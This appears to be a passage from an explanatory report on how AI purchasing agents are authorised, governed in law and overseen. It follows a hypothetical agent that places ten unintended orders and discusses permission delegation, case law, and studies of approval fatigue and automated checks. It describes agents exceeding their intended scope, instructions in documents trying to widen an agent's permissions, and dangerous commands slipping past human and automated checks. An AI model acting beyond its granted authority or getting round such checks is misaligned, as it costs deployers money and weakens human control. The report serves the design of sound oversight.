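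One remedy is to send the requester's identity with the order, so that the ordering system can check what both the agent and the trainee may do. Another is to let the agent use information from a source without letting that source expand the agent's permissions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient whom the user has already approved, but an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else cannot add that person to the approved list. A purchasing agent could likewise look up the code for packing tape in a supplier's catalogue, but nothing in the catalogue could raise the agent's budget.

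A more thorough remedy is to give the agent a separate, narrow permission for each job, such as ordering tape from one supplier, instead of a general permission that others could borrow. The trainee's request would then fail because the agent would have no permission to buy laptops. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces such permissions all the way from the user to the final tool.

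### Agents that delegate to other agents

If the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare prices and a third to place the order, it has to pass on some of its access. The price-comparison agent needs to read catalogues but not to spend money. If it receives a copy of the purchasing agent's token, a mistake while comparing prices can commit the wholesaler to a purchase. Permissions should therefore narrow at each step, which security researchers call attenuation. The third agent might receive permission to order only packing tape, from one supplier, for up to 3,000 euros, within the next half hour.

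Some tokens use cryptography to let each holder add restrictions before passing the token on, but not remove any. Ibrahim and Li argue that ordinary OAuth tokens suit chains of agents less well, because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued and a chain needs several nested tokens. They would instead record each delegation in a central graph, with conditions such as an expiry after ten seconds, and check the graph at every request. They support the design with proofs and with speed tests on synthetic data, but these don't show that it works in a company.

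Commercial products don't always narrow permissions when one agent calls another. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents calls a collaborating agent with its own role's permissions, not a reduced set of those the user delegated.

Narrowing each agent's permission also does not keep their total within the original limit. If the purchasing agent has a budget of 10,000 euros and gives two ordering agents 6,000 euros each, each has a smaller budget than the purchasing agent had, but together they can spend 12,000. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example, in which an agent with permission to buy one item asks two others to buy one each. The agents need a shared counter, and the system must check and reserve the remaining amount in a single step so that two agents cannot both claim it.

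*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes delegation as a series of decisions that assign a task and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. It calls for stricter limits on tasks that cannot be undone, such as sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. It also says that current models have a broad "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions carried out without scrutiny. If every agent in a long chain passes on whatever seems allowed, a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the end unchallenged. The researchers therefore want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and to question it or ask a person.

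Such an agent might have questioned the second identical order, which the budget would have allowed. But its caution would depend on the same model that chose the wrong product. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's restraint as a useful first filter and leave the final decision to separate software. That seems better when money is involved, because a budget limits spending even if the model misses a mistake.

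People also need a way to take permissions back. The easiest is to let them expire, but a task can end before its token expires. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user authorises an agent for an hour and withdraws the task after 45 minutes. A request at minute 50 should fail, even though the token has ten minutes left. Withdrawal should also reach any agents further down the chain, which is complicated when agents are shared. If the purchasing and facilities departments both use the price-comparison agent, ending the first department's delegation should not cut off the second.

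Revoking an agent's permission only affects its future actions. It can stop the agent from placing another order, but an order the supplier has already received has to be cancelled separately, and nobody can recall information the agent has already sent.

### What is solved and what is not

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security technology with seven requirements for authorizing agents. Within a single organisation, existing technology can do much of what is needed to identify the software behind a request, issue credentials that expire and keep a log that is hard to alter. It does much worse when a task crosses organisations, because no single party can see every step or make sure that a revocation takes effect everywhere. Several research systems can check each tool call before it runs, but no standard requires such a check.

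None of the ten families adequately limits what an agent can learn by combining sources it is allowed to read separately. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar, an inbox and location data could work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. A spending budget is much easier to enforce because the software only has to add up amounts. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that already track budgets.

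The hardest problem is turning an ordinary request into an enforceable limit. "Restock the packing tape" specifies no product code, quantity, supplier or price. A language model can propose these details, and Surapani and colleagues cite a system, PAuth, that derives narrower permissions from a request than ordinary OAuth consent would give. But if the agent's own model writes the limits, an error in interpreting the request may also produce limits that permit the mistake. The employee could check the proposed limits, but that takes time and attention. The company could instead write templates in advance. A restocking template might allow only products already in the warehouse, from their usual supplier, in quantities close to last month's sales. A template like this wouldn't work for an unusual purchase, but it looks like the most practical of the three options for routine orders.

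An agent can exceed a correctly written limit if the limit isn't passed on to the system that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the credential contains only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service can check it correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require that the controls allow only what the approved policy allows. Checking this requires an accurate description of what each tool can do, which someone has to update whenever the tool changes.

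Standards cover only parts of how an agent is given permission and limited. As of August 2026, OAuth 2.0 and several useful extensions were published standards, but its successor, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules cover the connection between an agent's software and a tool, but not a chain of several agents. One proposal to the body that maintains OAuth covers much more, but no working group had adopted it.

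In the United States, NIST is still at an early stage of its work on agent identity and authorization. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), raises basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Its blog posts on the subject include Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists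 the project as soliciting comments with no fixed deadline, and now uses "SI" where the concept paper used "AI".

NIST says that companies can already issue narrowly scoped tokens that work only with a particular service, but that adopting modern authorization systems does not automatically remove overly broad access. The wholesaler could therefore issue narrower tokens today, but it would have to write its own rules for what the agent should buy.

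### The record that has to survive

The log entry for product 7741 shows that the agent placed an order and that the system accepted it, but a board that wanted somebody to explain the loss would need more than this. Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap", in which a request comes from a known agent with a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys may reflect commercial interests, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that the gap appears to be common.

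A good record of the ten orders would let an investigator tell which of the possible causes was responsible. The employee's exact words would show whether the request was vague. The text the model received at each step would show whether the harness had dropped the earlier orders, and the model's instructions would show where the wrong product code first appeared. The limits in force that day, with the name of whoever set them, would show who had failed to limit the total. The record should also include the result of every check, what any other agents received and passed on, and the version of the model, since the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone investigates.

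The agent should not be able to edit this record. A common protection is to store with each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. When the wholesaler stops using the agent, it should deactivate the agent's identity rather than delete it, because otherwise the record will refer to an account that no longer exists. A full record may contain personal data and trade secrets, so the wholesaler also needs to limit who can read it and for how long.

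A cryptographic signature can show that somebody with the employee's key delegated the task, but not that the employee meant the agent to buy product 7741. The best evidence of what the employee meant is the original request and the limits attached to it, which may be spread across several companies. The wholesaler has the order log, the firm that built the agent may have the harness's records, and the supplier knows what arrived and when. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but an agent that buys tape probably isn't one. Unless the wholesaler's contracts require the other companies to keep their records and hand them over, the evidence may be gone before anyone asks for it.

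## When does the law treat an agent's action as authorised?

The ordering system accepted the ten orders because each was within the limit the wholesaler had set. Contract law determines whether the wholesaler owes the supplier 48,000 euros. It has long had rules for when one person's act commits another, though the details vary by country. The best-known statement of the US rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of court-made law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it is not binding.

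### How one person binds another

In law, an agent agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A legal agent is always a person or an organisation. Suppose a human buyer employed by the wholesaler had placed the ten orders. The wholesaler would have to pay if the buyer had actual or apparent authority, or if the wholesaler ratified the orders afterwards.

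The buyer has actual authority to place an order when the buyer reasonably believes, based on what the wholesaler has said and done, that the wholesaler wants it placed. A request to restock packing tape gives authority to buy tape and to take the usual steps, such as choosing a supplier. It would not normally cover ten loads of something else. But if the wholesaler's product list gave the wrong code for tape, the buyer's belief might be reasonable, and at least the first wrong order could be within the buyer's actual authority.

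Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when the supplier reasonably believes that the buyer may place the order, and that belief comes from something the wholesaler did, such as giving the buyer a job title or paying for earlier orders without complaint. The buyer's own assurances are not enough. If the wholesaler had told the buyer, but not the supplier, that the buyer must never spend more than 10,000 euros in a day, the supplier could still rely on orders above that limit.

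A principal ratifies an act by approving it afterwards, in words or by conduct. A wholesaler that learned what had happened and then sold the goods to its own customers would probably have ratified the purchase. It would need to know the important facts first, and it could not ratify only part of a single transaction.

A legal agent also owes duties to the principal. The buyer must be loyal, which rules out taking a secret commission from the supplier. The buyer must also work with reasonable care, follow lawful instructions, stay within the authority given, pass on relevant information and keep accounts. A buyer who breaks these duties may have to compensate the wholesaler. Someone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that they have the power to do so, so the supplier can usually claim against the buyer if the wholesaler is not bound.

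### Why software is ordinarily an instrument

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because both must be persons who can hold rights and owe obligations. Programs are instead "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument. No general rule of contract law gives software legal personhood, though some scholars would.

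Courts have taken a similar view for decades. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt* on the responsibility of deployers.

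Treating software as an instrument is simpler than applying agency law, but it can be harsher on the user. When a human buyer exceeds the authority the wholesaler gave, the wholesaler may escape the contract if the supplier had reason to know the buyer was doing so. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so the wholesaler can't use that defence, just as a company can't escape an order by arguing that its fax machine wasn't entitled to send it.

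### Contracts that programs make

Contracts rest on agreement, so lawyers in the 1990s worried about whether two computers could make one without any person knowing. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, removed that doubt by allowing "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person's review.

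The official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool and, as a general rule, makes whoever uses it responsible for the results. Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The definition depends on the absence of human review and does not mention goals, learning or language models, so it covers both the reorder script and the purchasing agent. The comment also anticipates programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggests that courts could interpret the definition to include them.

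Under the narrower rule in the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, which leaves the question to other law. The purchasing agent's actions seem easy to attribute to the wholesaler, because the wholesaler deployed the agent, connected it to its own account and used it to buy things.

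The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). A model law has no force until a country adopts it, and countries may change the text when they do. Under this one, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on the action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

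This provision serves part of the purpose that apparent authority serves for human representatives. It protects a supplier that had no reason for suspicion, without any inquiry into what the software believed.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Rules about mistakes often depend on what the other side knew. A supplier that realises a customer has typed 5,000 instead of 50 cannot simply hold the customer to the larger order. But if a program accepted the order, there may be no one who knew of the mistake at the time. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

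Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written largely by one of its directors. In April 2017, after an error by Quoine, the exchange's software stopped receiving outside prices and most offers disappeared from its market. The software then calculated that some borrowers no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether on their accounts at the best price available. The only offers left were from B2C2's program, at about ten bitcoin for each ether. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

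Quoine argued that the trades were void because of the customers' mistake, so the court had to decide what B2C2 had known. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and had no knowledge of their own. It therefore considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until it made the trades. He had included the price of ten bitcoin as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The majority found that he had not done so knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

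Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would obviously have recognised a serious error. On this approach, a company could not benefit from an absurd price merely because its staff were asleep when the program accepted it.

The majority's test is difficult to apply to a language model, because the people who trained the model did not write a rule for ordering product 7741 and the employee who asked for tape did not write the program. A court could look instead at what the deployer knew when it set up the agent, but the setup may have happened months earlier and had nothing to do with the disputed order. The trial judge in *Quoine* had suggested that the law might need a different approach for software that is not deterministic.

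### Does the wholesaler have to pay for the ten orders?

The wholesaler is probably bound by the order if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. The wholesaler chose to let the agent place orders through its account without review, and the orders looked like any others. The fact that nobody at the wholesaler wanted product 7741 is not a defence by itself. The supplier could not see the employee's request for tape or the limits in the ordering system.

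The answer is less certain if the supplier could have noticed something odd. The table shows what would probably happen if a human buyer had placed the orders, and what would happen under the UNCITRAL model law in a country that had adopted it.

| What the supplier knew | A human buyer placed the orders | The purchasing agent placed the orders |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler often places several orders of this kind in a day | The wholesaler must pay, because of apparent authority | The wholesaler must pay |
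| Ten orders arrived within an hour for a product the wholesaler had never bought | The wholesaler must pay for the first order, but the supplier's belief in the buyer's authority may become unreasonable after that | The supplier may be unable to rely on the later orders, if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected them |
| The head of purchasing had told the supplier that the wholesaler wanted only tape | The wholesaler need not pay | The supplier probably cannot rely on the orders |

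The wholesaler may struggle to show that it "could not reasonably have expected" repeated orders. Anyone who had read about the café in Stockholm would know that purchasing agents sometimes buy the same thing repeatedly. As such failures become better known, deployers may find it harder to claim that they were unexpected, but the supplier can then also be expected to recognise the pattern.

Under the ordinary law of mistake, much may depend on whether a person at the supplier read the orders. In many countries, the contracts would be at risk if a clerk saw ten identical orders and guessed that something was wrong. If the supplier's website accepted all ten automatically, a court following the majority's reasoning in *Quoine* would ask what the website's programmer had known, and the programmer had probably never thought about the wholesaler. A supplier could then improve its legal position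 by making sure that nobody read the orders. Mance's test and the model law avoid this result because what the supplier ought to have realised matters under both.

The US statute on electronic transactions is of little help to the wholesaler. It lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction under certain conditions, including that the electronic agent gave no opportunity to correct the error. An employee who mistyped a quantity on the supplier's website might qualify. The rule does not obviously cover an error by the purchasing agent, because no individual made it.

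The wholesaler's response to the error also affects whether it has to pay. If it reports the error the same afternoon and leaves the boxes unopened, it keeps whatever arguments it has against paying. If it sells the contents of the first delivery, it will probably have to pay for that delivery. But the ten orders may count as separate contracts, and then it could still dispute the other nine.

### Should courts apply agency law by analogy?

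Software cannot be a legal agent under current law, but courts could borrow some of the rules of agency law. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify the problems that arise when people delegate to AI. The agent may have information that its principal lacks, it has discretion that nobody can fully specify in advance, and it may not serve the principal's interests. Employers and clients have had these problems with human representatives for centuries, and agency law is largely a set of responses to them.

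The analogy is most useful on the question of scope. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that treating software as a legal agent would let courts separate what a user authorised from what the software did beyond that. If the purchasing agent ordered a yacht, the supplier should arguably have checked that the order was authorised, because apparent authority protects only a supplier who reasonably believes that it was. Under the instrument rule, courts have to reach the same result through the law of mistake, which did not develop for this purpose.

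Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also compares the user to a principal who delegates authority, and treats the user's prompt as the source of the agent's goals and limits. But Krook adds that an AI agent has a "third person in the room", the developer, whose instructions also restrict what it does. A human buyer normally has one employer to obey. The firm that built the wholesaler's purchasing agent might instruct it to favour a supplier that pays the firm a commission. A human buyer's duty of loyalty to the wholesaler would forbid following such an instruction, but the software owes no such duty, so the wholesaler would need a claim against the firm.

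Several parts of agency law do not transfer to AI agents. A legal agent agrees to take on the role, but the purchasing agent cannot give legal consent. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is disputed whether software has beliefs. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest avoiding this problem by judging AI by objective standards of conduct. A court could ask what a reasonable buyer would have understood "restock the packing tape" to mean, and compare the ten orders with that.

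Kolt accepts that the usual remedies for disloyal or careless representatives may also fail. A human buyer may behave well to keep a job or avoid a lawsuit, but these incentives don't apply to software. Monitoring is difficult when the agent acts faster than people can follow and its choices are hard to interpret. Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify what is missing and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure. Blycha and colleagues propose one example, a register that links each agent to an identified legal person, because current protocols establish an agent's technical permissions but not its legal authority.

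The most serious objection is that the supplier could be left with the loss. When a human buyer acts without authority and the wholesaler is not bound, the supplier can claim against the buyer. If courts let the wholesaler argue that its software had exceeded its authority, the supplier would have nobody equivalent to claim against, and deployers would have less reason to set sensible limits. Courts could reduce this problem by allowing the argument only when the supplier had reason to doubt the order. The results would then be close to those of the UNCITRAL provision, and it is unclear what calling the software an agent would add.

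### When the website's owner objects

A principal's authorisation settles matters between the principal and the agent, and often with the counterparty, but it does not necessarily entitle the agent to use somebody else's property. A wholesaler can send a human buyer to a supplier's showroom, but the supplier can still refuse to let the buyer in. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over how this principle applies to a website.

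Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use its store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon's complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. A string that revealed the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one.

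Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. The federal Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". PPC Land quotes wording, apparently from her order, that covers software able to act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on other companies' websites for a user, so the order could have covered an agent that stopped to ask for approval. The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

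Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously, like "an efficient human shopper", and that Perplexity is responsible for those actions because its servers direct them. Perplexity replied that the Assistant has no intentions beyond what its user tells it to do, and compared it to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. According to a report reposted by Stockopedia, one judge at the June hearing suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, and another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

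On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled for Perplexity. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Act applies to persons and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then asked who had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers, and based its answer on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed the store.

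The judges were also wary of turning ordinary shopping into a crime. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access had violated the Act, its customers might have been guilty of helping. The digital rights group EFF, whose brief the court quoted at length, called the outcome correct both legally and technically.

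The ruling does not establish that a user's permission is enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. The judges distinguished that case partly because nobody there disputed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. They did not decide whether Amazon's objection would outweigh the customer's consent if an AI company were the one accessing the site. They also left open whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company would be the one accessing the site, and whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

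So where an agent runs could matter a great deal. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent ran on its developer's servers and logged in to a supplier's website from there, the developer's computers would communicate directly with the supplier's. The developer would then have a weaker defence than Perplexity, even though the agent would place the same orders for the same customer. The agent's location seems a fragile basis for a general rule, and Judge Smith stressed that the decision was limited to the facts before the court and did not create a new legal regime for agentic AI.

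On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider its August ruling, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August ruling had only lifted the injunction and returned the case to the trial court, although Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*, describes it as a dismissal. In the latest reported step, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

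Amazon's newer approach relies more on contract. The appeals court had said in a footnote that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, and told users that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta said the agent cannot see passwords or payment details. Deutscher reports that each copy of Muse runs in an isolated virtual machine within Meta's infrastructure. If it browses from there, Meta may not be able to argue that only the user's computer contacted Amazon.

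A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a customer who sends an agent to a store that forbids agents may be the one breaking the terms of service, perhaps without having read them. A supplier to a business like the wholesaler could ban agents in its terms or allow those that identify themselves. If the ten orders had been labelled as placed by an AI agent, the supplier would have known that perhaps no person had checked them, and it would have had more reason to ask before shipping the second.

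## What does human oversight of an acting system require?

The wholesaler has to oversee its AI agent itself because it can't count on a supplier to query a strange order. Oversight means that a person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it while it works, or review its actions afterwards and reverse the bad ones.

### Before, during and after an action

| | Approval before | Supervision during | Review and reversal after |
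|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The agent waits for a person | A person has to react before the next harmful action | Somebody has to look while the action can still be undone |
| Information | The proposed action, its purpose and what came before it | A live view of each step | A complete record |
| Power | To refuse | To stop the agent safely | To undo, often with other people's help |
| Fast actions | Works, but slows the agent down | Usually fails | Damage builds up until somebody looks |
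| Numerous actions | Fails when people stop reading the requests | Fails when there is too much to watch | Works if the reviewer can sort or sample the record |
| Irreversible actions | Works if the approver notices the problem | Often too late | Fails |

To judge the first of the ten orders, a buyer would need to see not only "product 7741, 4,800 euros" but also the product's name, what the employee asked for and what the agent has already ordered. The wholesaler could instead have the buyer approve the whole purchase at once, since a plan to spend 48,000 euros on one product is easier to question than a single order for 4,800. But this works only if the agent plans all ten orders in advance. If it keeps ordering because the earlier orders have dropped out of its context, no plan will show the total.

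A supervisor can save less when the agent works quickly. If the agent places one order a minute and the second triggers an alert, a buyer who takes four and a half minutes to open the alert, work out what is wrong and press "stop" will stop it after six orders, worth 28,800 euros. If it placed one order an hour, the same buyer would stop it after two, worth 9,600 euros. The stop control also has to be precise. Shutting down the whole ordering system would block the human buyers too, and stopping the agent halfway through an order could leave the wholesaler unsure whether the supplier had received it.

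A reviewer who reads all ten of the day's orders together can see the pattern more easily than the approver or the supervisor can. But the wholesaler can't cancel the orders without the supplier's agreement, and if the goods are printed with the wholesaler's logo, the review may come too late.

### What developers disclose about their agents

How well a company can oversee an agent depends partly on the controls that come with the product. The 2025 AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about these controls and covers 30 products, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates, then screened the 95 they found down to those 30.

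Every product had to have write access and a choice of tools, and had to do most of its work independently, though it could rely on the user for critical decisions. It also had to adapt to new tasks and pursue high-level goals, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

A product also had to have attracted substantial public interest or come from a developer worth at least a billion dollars or belonging to one of several groups of leading AI companies. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general tasks. The purchasing agent would not qualify because it does only one job, although a wholesaler could probably build something similar on one of the business platforms in the Index.

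The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in total, covering matters such as its developer, technical design, controls and safety. They used only public information and sometimes opened an account to look at a product's interface, but did not test how any agent behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The Index grades autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

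| Type of product | Number | Usual level of autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 |
| Business platforms | 13 | 1 to 2 while staff set up the agent, often 3 to 5 afterwards | 69 of 104 |

The business platforms matter most for the wholesaler. Its staff might spend days choosing an agent's triggers and limits. An incoming email could then start the agent without anyone's involvement. Users of some browser agents can't easily intervene between making a request and seeing the result.

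Few of the products ask for approval at every step. Three agents for programmers require confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments, and five products have a mode that lets the user watch critical actions live. Ten products show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a limit.

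Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. For four that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to do so. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A wholesaler that used such a platform for purchasing and customer service might have to stop both just to stop the purchasing.

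The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Developers of 25 products disclose no results from their own safety tests, and only four products have a safety report that covers the agent itself, not just the model inside it. This matters for oversight because the harness, tools and approval settings can make the same model much safer or more dangerous.

A study of documentation can't show how well these controls work. One of the four products may have a stop button that its developer never described, and a documented button may take effect too late to prevent anything. Business customers may receive information that the public doesn't see. The Index can't show whether anyone watches the live view or reads the approval requests. Products also change after the cutoff. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was among the products that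 asked for confirmation at the end of 2025, but since August 2026 it has relied on an automated check by default in most plans.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence on how people use such controls, though mostly for programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, through which other companies build agents on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

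Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

The figures fit this interpretation, but they also fit others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching dangerous actions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Monitoring is also becoming more demanding. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The previous autumn, the threshold for the longest one in a thousand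 was less than 25 minutes.

The researchers also examined 998,481 tool calls made through the API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, but Claude, the model that classified the calls, tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Approving every step takes longer when there are more steps, so people may supervise complex tasks less closely even though mistakes in them are harder to spot.

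### Do people read approval requests?

Someone can approve an action without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Most of the individual requests were probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake.

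An experiment gives clearer evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session.

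Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and used the results to justify the new default. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, because losing a file in the test environment would not have harmed them, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant requests make people careless but wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the automated check.

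As an illustration, suppose a buyer has the same 13.6% chance of noticing that a purchase is wrong. The ten requests are nearly identical and come one after another, so a buyer who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. The chance of missing all ten could therefore be close to the 86% chance of missing one. If the requests were independent, it would be about 23% (0.864¹⁰).

People also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A company that requires approval for everything may end up with less oversight than one that rarely requires it, if its staff bypass the requests.

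An automated check is not itself human oversight, though people choose its rules and it can return decisions to them. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. At the wholesaler, software could similarly check each order against the product list and the budget, and a buyer would see only the orders that fail.

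### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

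- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These requirements cover supervision and reversal, but Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

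An "output" is easier to reverse when a system only gives advice. A recruiter can override a program's low ranking of a job applicant by ignoring it. If an agent has already emailed the rejection, the recruiter has to contact the applicant, who may have accepted another job by then. An agent's provider may therefore need to add a delay or an approval step to make reversal possible, though Article 14 mentions neither.

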